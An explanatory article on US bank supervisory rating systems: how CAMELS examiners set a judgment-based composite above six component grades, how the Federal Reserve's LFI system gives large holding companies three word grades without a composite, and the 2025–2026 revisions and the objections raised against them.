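# Composite and component ratings in bank supervision, and which would suit AI developers

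## What supervisory ratings are and how the two systems arose

A supervisory rating is a grade that a government supervisor gives a firm after examining it. According to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), bank supervisors in the United States grade more than 8,500 firms, from the smallest institutions to the largest banks in the world.

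Bank supervisors in the US use two main rating systems. Under CAMELS, the system for individual banks, examiners grade six areas and give the bank an overall grade, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses the large financial institution (LFI) rating system for the biggest banking groups. Its examiners grade three areas in words and give no overall grade. Ratings for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, could follow either structure or a third, and the choice is still open.

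### What examiners do and why they give grades

A bank supervisor is a public agency that checks on individual banks. It usually writes rules as well, but supervision is the part of its work that involves examining banks directly. Several agencies share this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters, regulates and supervises national banks and federal savings associations, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Federal Reserve and state authorities cover the other banks, and the National Credit Union Administration covers credit unions.

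An examiner is the person an agency sends to inspect a bank. Examiners normally conduct on-site examinations every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks that qualify. Nearly 200 more banks may move to the longer interval under a rule of September 2026, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. Examiners study how the bank decides whom to lend to, how many of its borrowers have fallen behind, and whether it could meet a wave of withdrawals. They also review its audits and internal controls, and judge whether the directors understand and control the risks that the managers are taking. They record their findings and the ratings in a report of examination.

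Such a report is long and specific to one bank. Supervisors could not compare several thousand of them to see which banks need attention first, but grades on a common scale make that easy. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the agencies agree on common standards for examinations, described the ratings' uses in similar terms when it proposed changes to CAMELS in May 2026 (FFIEC, 2026). Supervisors use the ratings to identify institutions that need special attention and to decide how much concern each one warrants. Supervisors and Congress also use them to follow trends across the industry.

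The council took its account of how ratings affect banks from a 2021 paper by Bergin and Stiroh. A rating tells a bank's managers what the supervisor thinks of them. A bad rating also brings legal restrictions that directly limit the bank's risks, and the system as a whole gives banks a reason to behave well before an examiner arrives. The structure of a rating matters because the law ties these restrictions to particular grades, and someone has to decide which grades trigger them.

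Supervisors keep the ratings of individual institutions confidential. *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (FFIEC, 1996) calls CAMELS an internal rating system, and until that year even the banks did not see all their ratings. The FDIC began to include the grades for separate areas in its examination reports only after September 1996, and the FFIEC asked the other agencies to do the same by January 1997. A bank's directors and senior managers now see every grade, while outsiders see only aggregate figures. For example, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve report in which roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion of assets counted as "well managed", a legal status that depends on ratings.

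The public never sees the overall grade in CAMELS, so the grade cannot exist to give the public something simple to read. That may be a good reason for an overall grade in some other industry.

### The bank and the company that owns it

CAMELS and the LFI system do not rate the same thing. A bank, for the purposes of the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, is broadly an institution whose deposits the FDIC insures, or one that both takes deposits payable on demand and makes commercial loans. A bank holding company is a company that controls a bank. The U.S. Code gives three ways of having control:

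- owning, controlling or having the power to vote 25% or more of any class of the bank's voting shares;
- controlling the election of a majority of its directors;
- exercising a controlling influence over its management or policies, if the Federal Reserve Board so finds after notice and a hearing.

The holding company need not take a single deposit itself. It may own several banks, and other businesses beside them.

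JPMorgan Chase & Co., for instance, is a holding company whose shares investors buy. It owns JPMorgan Chase Bank, a national bank where customers have their accounts. The OCC examines the bank and gives it CAMELS ratings, while the Federal Reserve examines the holding company and rates it under the LFI system.

The two systems operate side by side. The LFI system covers a small number of very large, complicated groups, while CAMELS covers institutions ranging from small-town credit unions to the bank inside JPMorgan. If one rating structure appears to work better than the other, differences between the firms may be the reason.

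### Components, composites and ordinal scales

A component rating is a grade for one area of a firm, such as liquidity, which is its ability to make payments as they fall due. Examiners might give a bank a 3 for liquidity, however good its profits are, if it funds long-term loans with money that its lenders can withdraw at short notice and has no ready replacement.

A composite rating is a single grade for the whole firm, given in addition to its component ratings. If the same bank has ample capital, sound loans and able managers, examiners might well give it a composite of 2. They choose the composite by judgment rather than by averaging the components.

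Both kinds of grade are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no measured distance between them. Similarly, nobody can tell from the finishing places in a race whether the winner was ahead by a tenth of a second or ten minutes. Under the CAMELS definitions that the Federal Reserve (1996) published, a bank with a composite of 1 or 2 gives supervisors no material concern. At 3 failure appears unlikely, at 4 it is a distinct possibility, and at 5 it is highly probable. A move from 3 to 4 is therefore a much larger change than a move from 1 to 2, though each is one digit. Averages of such grades mislead for the same reason. A bank with a 1 and a 5 has the same average as a bank with two 3s, but it would be odd to treat the two as equally safe.

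### From 1979 to 2026

The FFIEC adopted the first version of CAMELS on 13 November 1979 so that different agencies would judge institutions on the same terms. Its formal name was, and still is, the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System. Examiners rated five components, whose initials gave the system the name CAMEL: capital adequacy, asset quality (mainly how likely borrowers are to repay), management, earnings and liquidity. They also gave a composite rating.

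In December 1996 the FFIEC added a sixth component, sensitivity to market risk, meaning the harm that a change in interest rates or other market prices could do to the bank, and CAMEL became CAMELS. Examiners had already tested the new version in 185 examinations. Some commenters objected that examiners already considered market risk under the other components. The FFIEC agreed, so it expected the new component to leave composite ratings unchanged. It added the component to give supervisors more detail. Under the old system, poor grades for earnings and liquidity did not show whether a bank had also managed its exposure to interest rates badly. Supervisors expected the new component rating to give them this information even when a bank's composite rating stayed the same.

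The Federal Reserve introduced a rating system for holding companies in 2004, called RFI/C(D). R stands for risk management, F for financial condition, and I for the impact that the group's other businesses might have on its banks. C is the composite rating, and D covers the group's depository institutions, meaning its banks. This system also used a scale from 1 to 5, and it applied to bank holding companies of all sizes.

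After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Federal Reserve built a separate supervision programme for the largest groups, focused on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The 2004 ratings fitted this programme badly because examiners might do a great deal of work on a firm's capital, yet the ratings had no heading under which the result would stand out. The Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution Rating System; Regulations K and LL* (2018) gives this mismatch as the reason for a new system. The LFI system has a component rating for each of the three areas, with four grades expressed in words, and no composite. It took effect on 1 February 2019. The Fed scheduled the first grades for early 2019 at the firms that posed the greatest risk to the financial system, and for early 2020 at the rest. Holding companies with less than $100 billion of assets stayed on the 2004 system.

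Both systems have changed again recently. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Board's *Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System* relaxed the test for whether a large firm's three grades make it well managed, and the new test applied from 16 January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Revamps Rating System for Big Banks and Insurers*. On 4 December 2026, the FFIEC (2026) finalised a revision of CAMELS that ties the ratings more closely to material financial risks and keeps the composite and the six components. The council can only recommend the revision to its member agencies, and OCC examiners will keep using the existing version until the OCC adopts the change, Newsroom America reported the same day.

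### "Well managed" in the law

Much of the legal force of these grades comes from the term "well managed" in the Bank Holding Company Act. Section 2 of the Act, as published by the Federal Reserve, applies the term to an examined company or bank that, at its most recent examination or a later review, achieved a CAMEL composite of 1 or 2, "or an equivalent rating under an equivalent rating system", and at least a satisfactory rating for management, if examiners gave one. (The Act still uses the older name.) If a firm has not yet received an examination rating, the Federal Reserve Board decides whether its managerial resources are satisfactory.

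A bank with a 3 for either its composite or its management rating is not well managed, even if the other rating is a 2, because a 3 is below satisfactory.

A holding company may elect to become a financial holding company if it and all its banks are well managed and well capitalised. It can then enter businesses such as underwriting and dealing in securities. Well-managed status can also allow a company to make certain purchases of financial firms without the Federal Reserve's prior approval, and to buy banks in other states where state law might otherwise block the purchase.

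The definition fits CAMELS easily but the LFI system rather awkwardly, because a large group has no composite rating that could be a 1 or a 2. The Federal Reserve therefore treats the three component ratings, taken together, as equivalent to a composite rating.

### Two questions that look like one

The two systems can be contrasted by whether they use numbers or words, or by whether they give one grade or several, but these are separate distinctions.

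| System | In use since | What it rates | How examiners write the grades | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELS | 1979 | Banks, savings associations and credit unions | Digits, 1 to 5 | Yes |
| RFI/C(D) | 2004 | Holding companies; now mainly those below $100 billion | Digits, 1 to 5 | Yes |
| LFI | 2019 | Large holding companies | Words, four grades | No |

All three systems use digits where there is a composite and words where there is not, but nothing requires this. The Federal Reserve could number its four LFI grades without giving large groups a composite, and the agencies could replace the CAMELS digits with words and still give every bank an overall grade. When the Fed asked for comments on the LFI proposal in 2017, commenters raised the lack of a composite and the choice of scale as separate complaints.

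Whether to write digits or words is the less important of the two questions, because the CAMELS digits already stand for words. A capital rating of 1 means strong, 2 satisfactory, 3 less than satisfactory, 4 deficient and 5 critically deficient. The Act uses both styles in one definition, with a number for the composite and the word "satisfactory" for management. People are more likely to add up or average digits than words, because digits look like quantities. An ordinal scale doesn't justify either operation, whichever notation is used.

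Whether there is an overall grade matters far more. To give one, an examiner has to decide how far strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, and record that decision for the bank's directors to read. A supervisor who gives only component ratings can avoid the decision until someone needs a single answer about the whole firm. The Bank Holding Company Act requires such an answer, because under the Act a company either is well managed or is not. For the large groups, the Federal Reserve therefore has to weigh strengths against weaknesses in the rule that turns three grades into a yes or a no.

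## The CAMELS composite: one number set by judgment

Examiners choose each of a bank's seven CAMELS ratings (six components and one composite) by comparing what they found with written descriptions of the five possible ratings. No formula is used to calculate the composite from the components, so two competent examiners can agree on all six component ratings and still give different composites.

### From findings to component ratings

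Examiners start from findings, which are specific facts about a bank. They might find that many borrowers have fallen behind on their property loans, or that the bank has no workable plan for raising cash if large depositors leave. They sort these findings under evaluation factors, which the FFIEC lists for them to consider under each component. In the text that the FFIEC adopted in 1996, capital adequacy has eight factors, including the level and quality of capital, the volume of problem assets, the reasonableness of dividends and the bank's access to new capital. Management has twelve, including the board's oversight, internal controls, audits, compliance with the law, how managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors, and whether anyone is ready to succeed them.

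The factors are unweighted and listed in no order of importance. Examiners may consider others, because each list opens with the words "but not limited to". They also adjust their expectations to the bank. A small lender that does only traditional business can earn good ratings with basic controls, while a large bank with many kinds of business needs detailed and formal controls.

The examiners then pick the description that fits best. A 3 for capital means that the bank's capital does not fully support its risks, so a bank can meet every legal minimum and still get a 3 if examiners think its loans are riskier than the minimums allow for. Other examiners may have checked the bank's computer systems, trust business or compliance with consumer protection law. Their findings also count, mostly towards the management rating and the composite.

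Some commenters complained in 1996 that the rating process was subjective. The FFIEC agreed, but said that nobody could eliminate judgment and that experienced examiners who knew the bank could apply it reasonably. It also kept comparisons with similar banks out of the rating definitions because it did not want examiners to rely too heavily on statistics to justify a rating.

### From six grades to one

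The composite has its own five descriptions. In the 1996 version, they cover the bank's condition, the worst component rating that normally goes with each composite rating, and how the supervisor will respond.

| Composite | Condition of the bank | Worst component normally allowed | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, with only minor weaknesses | 2 | None beyond routine |
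| 2 | Fundamentally sound; moderate weaknesses that directors and managers can and will correct | 3 | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses; managers may be unable or unwilling to fix them in good time | 4 | More than normal supervision, perhaps with enforcement action |
| 4 | Serious deficiencies that the bank is not resolving; failure is a distinct possibility | No limit | Close attention and, in most cases, formal enforcement action |
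| 5 | Critically deficient; failure is highly probable | No limit | Continuous attention; the bank needs outside help to survive |

As the third column shows, a composite can normally be no more than one grade better than the bank's worst component. Suppose a bank has five 2s and a 5 for liquidity. Its average is 2.5, but the definitions point to a composite of 4 or 5. A bank that cannot pay what it owes next week is in danger however good its loans are. CAMELS therefore limits compensation, which means letting a good grade in one area offset a bad grade in another. This limit is soft, since the FFIEC wrote "generally" into the first three definitions.

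Within that limit, examiners set the composite by judgment. The FFIEC stated in 1996 that the composite "is not derived by computing an arithmetic average" of the components. Examiners may give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank's situation, and may consider any other factor that bears significantly on its soundness. The FFIEC gave the new market-risk component as an example. Most banks at the time faced little market risk beyond changes in interest rates, so the council expected examiners not to overemphasise that component, but they might give it more weight at a bank with a large trading business. A formula with fixed weights could not make that adjustment, although the FDIC uses one to price deposit insurance.

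Examiners must give one component, management, "special consideration" when they set the composite. The FFIEC reasoned that a bank's future depends a good deal on whether its managers can respond to changing business conditions and to the risks of new products. The management rating is therefore partly a forecast, unlike the ratings for capital and earnings, which describe the bank as it is now. The FFIEC did not say how much extra weight management should get.

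### A bank that could be a 2 or a 3

Take an invented bank with a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else. In CAMELS order its ratings are 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, and their average is

(2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 6 = 13/6 ≈ 2.17.

Management was rated 3 because the internal audit department is understaffed and managers have not yet fixed two loan review problems that examiners raised a year ago.

An examiner who wants to give a composite of 2 can point out that no component is worse than a 3, but also has to show that the weaknesses are moderate and that the directors and managers are able and willing to correct them. As evidence, the examiner might cite the two auditors the bank has just hired and the review it has already done of its largest loans. A composite of 2 also requires satisfactory risk management overall, but this bank has a less than satisfactory grade for management. The two grades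 are easier to reconcile if the trouble lies mainly with the board, because a management 3 covers a board whose performance needs improvement as well as a bank whose risk controls fall short.

A colleague could defend a composite of 3 from the same six ratings. A 3 requires supervisory concern in only one component area, so the colleague would not need a second poor rating. The reasons would have to come from the facts behind the management rating. The managers have had a year to act and have done little, which suggests they cannot or will not. If the bank is also expanding quickly into construction loans, bad lending that nobody reviews could do more damage than before. The special consideration given to management would then justify the 3.

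If management has a weight of *w* and the other five components share the rest, the weighted average is 3*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + *w*. It rounds up to 3 only when *w* is at least one half, compared with one sixth under equal weights. An examiner who gives this bank a 3 is therefore acting as though management mattered at least as much as the other five components together. Because the grades are ordinal, this figure is only a rough indication of how much special consideration can affect the composite.

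The case for a composite of 3 would be much weaker if the 3 were for earnings instead of management, because the bank would have capable managers to deal with the problem and the examiner would have no instruction to give earnings extra weight. The 3 for management already legally disqualifies the bank from well-managed status, so the composite mainly determines how closely supervisors will watch it. With a 3 for earnings and a 2 for management, the composite alone would determine whether the bank had that status.

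### How much management has counted

Before proposing changes in 2026, the supervisory agencies analysed CAMELS ratings from 2000 to 2025. The FFIEC reported their finding that management had influenced composite ratings more than any other component, particularly in recent years. Composite and component ratings generally moved together, but the strength of the relationship varied significantly over time. The FFIEC published no coefficients with this summary and did not describe the method, so outsiders cannot tell how much more influence management had than the other components.

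Banks took the finding as confirmation of an old complaint. Greg Baer, head of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, said the council had acknowledged management's "undue weight", according to American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul*. The agencies found only that management was influential. Whether its influence was undue depends on how well management ratings identify the banks that later get into trouble.

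The finding also has fairly innocent explanations. Examiners had instructions to give management special consideration, and management's large influence may simply mean that they followed them. The management rating also overlaps with the composite by design, because one of its twelve factors is the bank's overall performance and risk profile. A bank in poor condition will tend to get a poor management rating for that reason alone, and the two ratings will move together even if neither causes the other. Finally, in good years most banks have ample capital and few bad loans, so the financial components may hardly differ from bank to bank, and management may account for most of the differences between composites. The published summary gives no way to tell these explanations from the one that the banks prefer.

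### One weakness, several grades

Bankers also complain that examiners count a single weakness more than once. This can happen to the bank with no workable plan for raising cash. Under the 1996 factors, examiners judge liquidity partly by management's ability to control the bank's liquidity position, including its contingency funding plans, so they may lower the liquidity rating. They may also lower the management rating, because competent managers would have had a plan. Examiners then set the composite with two poor ratings in front of them, and they give the management rating special consideration.

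Commenters raised this in 1996. The FFIEC accepted that the lists overlapped but rejected the phrase "double counting", and described the result as a balanced assessment of how one factor can affect several areas. Its example was problem loans, which affect the ratings for asset quality, capital and earnings.

That answer works well for problem loans, which worsen a bank's assets, reduce its profits and eventually use up its capital, so each of the three poor grades reflects a real effect. It works less well for the missing plan, a single defect whose main danger is that the bank runs out of cash. A second poor grade is justified only if the examiner has learned something more about the managers, for example that they knew about the gap and ignored it.

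The FFIEC made one concession in 1996, when it removed compliance with laws from the factors for every component except management. In 2026 it proposed replacing general references to management's ability to control risk in the other five components with specific practices. This would reduce the overlap, but some would remain because liquidity would still cover contingency funding plans and management would still cover controls and oversight. The FFIEC asked commenters whether its changes would effectively limit the use of a single finding in several ratings.

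The Bank Policy Institute wanted a more drastic remedy, and its executive vice president, Tabitha Edgens, proposed abolishing the management component, according to American Banker's *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (2026). Poor governance would then affect a bank's ratings only through its demonstrated effect on material financial risk. This would remove most of the double counting, but examiners would have no component in which to record a breakdown in controls that had not yet endangered the bank's finances.

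### What the FFIEC proposed in May 2026

The FFIEC released its proposal on 19 May 2026, and the central changes would narrow and refocus the management component, according to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026). The proposal would delete the sentence about special consideration because the FFIEC thought examiners could read it as making the other five components less important.

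Examiners would also stop considering four of the twelve management factors: depth and succession, responsiveness to auditors and supervisors, willingness to serve the community's banking needs, and the bank's overall performance. For any component, they could use an unlisted factor only if exceptional circumstances or evolving business practices justified it, and they would have to document and explain the choice.

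The most important change was that examiners would generally give management a 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness resulted in "material financial risk" to the bank. They could also do so for unreliable financial reporting, a failure to safeguard the bank's assets, or significant breaches of the law. Findings from the specialist examinations would count only if they affected the bank's overall financial condition, posed material financial risk or showed significant breaches of the law.

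Under these rules the invented bank would probably get a 2 for management. Examiners would no longer consider how slowly its managers answered them, and a short-staffed audit department does not by itself put the bank's finances at material risk. With all six components rated 2, the composite would almost automatically be a 2 as well.

If the examiner can show that unreviewed construction loans have exposed the bank to a large loss, however, management would keep its 3, and a composite of 3 would be easier to defend than it is now. The proposed definition of a composite 3 covers less than satisfactory financial performance, or inadequate risk management that results in material financial risk. A composite of 2 would generally require that weaknesses in risk management did not result in such a risk. An examiner who had given management a 3 because of material financial risk would therefore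 have trouble explaining a composite of 2. The proposal would make poor management ratings rarer, but each one could do more to lower the composite, even without special consideration.

For this reason American Banker overstated the protection for banks when it reported that a poor management score alone could not downgrade an otherwise strong bank. The claim is closer to the truth for a composite of 4 or worse, because weak risk management alone would not support so low a grade unless it created material financial risk or visibly weakened the bank's finances.

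The FFIEC also asked for views on two stronger limits that were not in the draft. The first was an expectation that no single component should drive the composite, with additional justification from the examiner if one did. The second was an expectation that management should rarely be graded less than satisfactory when all the other components are satisfactory. Both would apply to the invented bank, whose examiner would need to justify the 3 for management and then the composite of 3 that rested on it. The American Fintech Council supported less reliance on any single component in its comment letter.

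The draft also left out the statement that the composite is not an arithmetic average. The composite still would not have been one, because the proposed overview contained no formula and allowed examiners to give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank's financial condition and risks. But an examiner whose composite is worse than the average of the components can cite the old statement in response to the bank's most obvious objection. Without it, and with a duty to justify any composite driven by one component, examiners would have had a reason to stay close to the average.

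### The case for the change and the objections

Supporters of the proposal want examiners to spend less time on paperwork. Travis Hill, the chairman of the FDIC, said it would shift the emphasis from a bank's risk management process to what materially affects its financial condition, though controls would remain relevant. The FFIEC also cited a 2017 paper by Kupiec and colleagues, who found substantially lower loan growth at banks after a downgrade. If examiners downgrade a sound bank over immaterial defects in its procedures, its customers may get fewer loans with no gain in safety.

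The council did not define "material financial risk". More than 60 people and organisations sent comment letters, and both supporters and opponents found the term too ambiguous, American Banker reported. William Mellin, who heads the New York Credit Union Association, warned that leaving it undefined could preserve the discretion that the council was trying to limit. An examiner would have to decide how large and how likely a possible loss must be to count as material, and whether to measure it against capital or a year's profits. Two examiners could decide differently, and one could give a bank a 2 for management while the other gave it a 3. Examiners would then still be making the judgment that the council wanted to take out of the composite, but one step earlier, when they rated the component.

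Other critics argued that financial measures lag behind events. A bank that lends carelessly may look healthy at first because it collects fees and interest on the new loans, and its losses appear only when borrowers stop paying. An examiner who looks at how the bank approves loans can see the problem before then. James Hunsanger of Michigan State University Federal Credit Union wrote in his letter that auditors often find weaknesses before any losses occur. He asked the council to accept objective evidence that a weakness was reasonably likely to create material financial risk if the bank did nothing about it.

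His point does not apply to every reading of the proposal, because an examiner could find material financial risk at a bank that was still profitable. But a cautious examiner who expects the bank to appeal may wait for bad figures, because a rating based on them is easier to defend. In *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, Clifford Rossi (2026) argued that less scrutiny of management would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of future trouble. The FFIEC itself accepted that banks might neglect risk controls that no longer affected their ratings, and that the new ratings might contain less information than the old ones, though it thought this unlikely. It also cited research on bank failures in which the existing ratings were more informative than balance-sheet figures alone.

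Critics named several dangers that appear late or never on a balance sheet. Alix (2026), in *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*, reported worries about a failure of computer systems or the sudden departure of a chief executive. Succession planning, which prepares a bank for such a departure, was one of the factors the council wanted to drop. David Herndon, the state bank commissioner of Kansas, objected to that deletion in particular and called management the most important of the six components. One critic quoted by Banking Dive wanted ratings to reflect how well a bank manages cyber, technology, compliance and operational risks as well as financial ones.

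Karen Petrou, who runs the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, took a position between the two camps. According to American Banker's *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate*, she thought management was often an early indicator of trouble, but only when examiners assess it properly. She wanted a largely quantitative measure, with benchmarks for matters such as executive pay and board composition. If the agencies could not produce one, she wanted them to drop the component. Benchmarks would make the grades easier to compare and challenge, but they would not help much with the invented bank, where the trouble is that managers were slow to fix two known problems.

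Peter Sullivan, the general counsel of Flagstar Bank, objected to the system on legal grounds. He wrote that the agencies created the ratings as an internal tool, but that the ratings acquired legal and financial consequences over the years without their standards ever going through a formal rulemaking. He told the agencies to hold a rulemaking or return the ratings to internal use. His objection explains some of the pressure on the composite. Few banks would care how examiners weighed management if supervisors used the rating only to decide where to look next, but because the composite can restrict a bank's acquisitions, banks have good reason to ask how examiners arrive at it.

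### The final revision of December 2026

When the FFIEC announced the final revision on 4 December 2026, its chair, Michelle Bowman, praised the revised system's "clear, specific factors". Her remark suggests the narrower lists of factors survived in some form.

The council did not address each of its May proposals in the announcement. It did not say whether it had dropped special consideration, whether it had kept the threshold for poor management ratings, or whether a composite driven by one component would need extra justification. It also did not mention a definition of material financial risk or the return of the sentence saying that the composite is not an average. A switch to a fixed formula is unlikely, because the council said the basic structure was unchanged.

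Each agency still has to adopt the new text. In December 1996 the council asked its members to start using that year's version by 1 January 1997, less than two weeks after publishing it. The Federal Reserve did so with a letter that replaced its earlier instructions. This time the OCC is moving more slowly. Comptroller Jonathan Gould praised the revision but said only that his agency would consider the recommendation and expected to issue its own proposal shortly, Newsroom America reported. If other agencies move faster, examiners could for a time apply different standards to national and state banks, which would defeat the purpose of a uniform system. Until the OCC acts, its examiners will keep giving management special consideration at every national bank, including JPMorgan Chase Bank.

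## The large-institution system: three grades and no composite

The Federal Reserve's examiners give JPMorgan Chase & Co., the company that owns JPMorgan Chase Bank, one grade for capital, one for liquidity, and one for governance and controls. They don't give it a composite rating.

Under its 2018 rule, the Federal Reserve gives the same three grades to most holding companies with at least $100 billion of assets and to the US holding companies of foreign banks with at least $50 billion. A domestic group leaves the system only when its average assets over four quarters fall below $95 billion, so a small dip does not change how examiners rate it. In the third quarter of 2025 the system covered 36 firms. The eight largest and most complex American groups alone had $16.7 trillion of assets at the end of that year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*.

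### What each component covers

The first component is capital planning and positions. Capital is, roughly, the part of a firm's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. Examiners judge whether the firm has enough of it to meet legal requirements, pay what it owes and keep lending in good times and bad. They also judge how well the firm works out how much capital it needs, which depends on its controls, its plans for a shortfall and how harsh a downturn it assumes. A firm can get a failing grade for poor planning even if it has plenty of capital today.

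Some commenters on the 2017 proposal wanted a firm to receive a satisfactory capital grade, or at least be presumed to deserve one, whenever the Federal Reserve had not objected to its capital plan. The Federal Reserve refused to link the two automatically because it wanted the grade to reflect all its supervisory work on the firm's capital.

The grade for liquidity risk management and positions follows the same pattern. Examiners compare the firm's liquidity with the legal requirements and check whether the firm depends too heavily on a few sources of funding. They then look at how it measures the risk of running short and how it makes funding decisions.

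The governance and controls grade covers the board of directors, the managers who run each line of business, and the risk managers and internal auditors who check on them. Under the rule, a good board sets a clear strategy and a limit on risk, and holds senior managers accountable for keeping to both. It also tells them what information it needs and protects the independence of risk managers and auditors. At the eight largest American groups, examiners also assess recovery planning, which covers the firm's options for repairing its finances without extraordinary government support.

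The large-institution system does not grade two CAMELS components, asset quality and earnings, separately. Examiners consider them within each of the three components, so many bad loans at a large group would probably lower its capital grade. The 2004 system for holding companies had four smaller grades under risk management and four under financial condition. A few commenters wanted to keep something similar because it helped firms find their defects. The Federal Reserve replied that the strength of a firm's capital position is closely tied to the quality of its capital planning, and that firms would get specific feedback during the year.

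Each component grade already combines different things. A failing grade for capital could mean that the firm has too little capital or that it plans badly, and its directors have to read the examiners' explanation to find out which.

### The four grades

All three components use the same scale. The definitions include the phrase "safe and sound", the usual legal term for a bank that operates prudently and is not in danger of failing.

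| Grade | Definition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly Meets Expectations | The firm's practices and capabilities broadly meet supervisory expectations, and it has the strength and resilience to stay safe and sound through a range of conditions. Any problems it must correct are unlikely to threaten that. | The firm corrects the problems |
| Conditionally Meets Expectations | Certain material weaknesses, financial or operational, may put the firm's prospects of staying safe and sound at risk if it does not resolve them in good time in the normal course of business. | The firm and the Federal Reserve work out a timetable; failure to resolve the weaknesses in good time would most likely bring a Deficient grade |
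| Deficient-1 | Financial or operational deficiencies put those prospects at significant risk, and the firm cannot fix them in the normal course of business. | The firm must take timely corrective action, may face enforcement action and may struggle to get approval to expand |
| Deficient-2 | Financial or operational deficiencies threaten the firm's safety and soundness, or have already made it unsafe and unsound. | The firm must act immediately and show that its contingency plans would work; formal enforcement action is very likely and approval to expand unlikely |

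The two failing grades differ mainly in timing. A Deficient-1 firm might not survive a bad year but is not in material danger now, while a Deficient-2 firm is already in danger.

The boundary between Conditionally Meets Expectations and Deficient-1 depends on whether a firm can fix a problem in the "normal course of business". The Federal Reserve told commenters that a firm can do so if it does not need to materially change its business model, its finances, or its governance and control structures or practices. Suppose a firm's internal tests underestimate how fast its corporate depositors would leave in a panic. If better data and a revised model would solve the problem, the definitions point to the conditional grade. If the firm has to replace a large share of its funding, they point to Deficient-1. Examiners under this system first ask how big the repair is, whereas CAMELS examiners choosing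 between a composite of 2 and a 3 ask whether the managers are able and willing to correct a weakness.

The original 2018 rule contained a strong presumption that a firm graded Deficient-1 would face formal or informal enforcement action. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve replaced this with a statement that such a firm may face action, depending on the facts. It also disclosed that it had sometimes taken no action even under the old wording. It kept the presumption for Deficient-2 and did not change the criteria for any of the four grades.

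A Deficient-1 firm that wants approval to expand must show that it is making sustained progress on its problems and that the expansion would neither worsen them nor distract it from fixing them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wondered in *New Supervisory Rating System for Large Banking Organizations*, its memorandum on the 2018 rule, whether any bank would ever meet these conditions in practice.

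The system has no written weights, but the same failing grade can also matter more in one component than in another. The Federal Reserve may declare a firm to be in "troubled condition", a legal designation that brings further restrictions. It does not presume that a Deficient-1 firm is in troubled condition, but the 2018 rule makes the designation more likely if the firm is weak in capital or liquidity than if its only failing is in governance or controls.

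### How examiners arrive at a grade

Large firms go through several examinations a year. Some are horizontal reviews, in which examiners look at the same subject in several firms, such as how each estimates its losses in a recession. Others cover a single firm. Examiners also use the work of other agencies, which matters a good deal at a group like JPMorgan, where the OCC examines the main bank.

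When examiners find a deficiency serious enough to require correction, they issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. Nearly every large firm probably has some of these open. At the end of 2025 the eight largest American groups had 121, an average of about 15 each, and the other 16 American groups above $100 billion had 162, an average of about 10. An open matter therefore cannot be enough for a bad grade, and the definition of Broadly Meets Expectations allows for problems that need correcting.

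Examiners base each grade on how material the open matters are, and no formula converts the number of matters into a grade. In the 2018 rule's example for governance and controls, a single significant deficiency in the management of one important business line could justify a Deficient-1, even if the firm met expectations in every other respect. Examiners may also count one deficiency in more than one component when they think a full assessment requires it, so the complaint about double counting in CAMELS could arise here too.

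The Federal Reserve has recently changed what counts as a serious finding. In October 2025 it adopted operating principles under which examiners would concentrate on significant threats to safety and soundness and give less priority to shortcomings in procedure or documentation, according to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026). In February 2026 it began to review every open matter about safety and soundness. It closed some and turned others into "observations", a milder category, if they carried no significant probability of significant harm to the firm's finances. Examiners base grades partly on these findings, so a firm's grade could improve without any change in the firm or in the definition of the grade. Nobody outside the Federal Reserve can yet say how often this has happened. Campbell reported that the number of open matters fell substantially at banks of all sizes in 2025,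 but that the principles were adopted too late in the year to tell how much they had contributed.

The Federal Reserve has also changed its horizontal reviews. Until 2026, it put all or nearly all large firms below the top eight through the same review with the same scope. It now reviews smaller groups of similar firms and may leave some firms out. Examiners can fit the work to each firm's risks and report back sooner, but they have fewer chances to compare every firm on the same question. Those comparisons were one way to check that a Deficient-1 meant the same at one firm as at another.

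After examiners propose a grade, more senior staff review it at several levels before the Federal Reserve tells the firm. Each firm received its first three grades together. Since then, the Federal Reserve has been able to update each grade separately when the relevant work is complete, and it must update each at least once a year. A firm's capital grade may therefore date from March and its governance grade from the previous autumn. With a composite, examiners would have to reconsider the whole firm after every update or let the overall grade go out of date.

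### Why four grades and no "Strong"

The Federal Reserve chose the three components to match its supervision programme for large firms. It chose four grades mainly because examiners had hardly ever given a large firm a 1 or a 5 under the 2004 system. One commenter feared that a shorter scale would be less nuanced and would lead to accidental downgrades. But if examiners used only 2, 3 and 4 in practice, four usable grades allow finer distinctions than the old scale did.

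The Federal Reserve added the conditional grade so that a firm would have notice of a material problem, and time to fix it, before it suffered legal consequences. Sullivan & Cromwell thought this was perhaps the most important change in the rule, because bankers widely believed that examiners under the old system had downgraded firms to a 3 as soon as they found a material weakness. The law firm also asked what would happen to groups that already had a 3. Presumably a conditional grade would free them from the restrictions that came with a 3, and a Deficient-1 would not. The old and new grades do not correspond, so nobody could have converted them mechanically.

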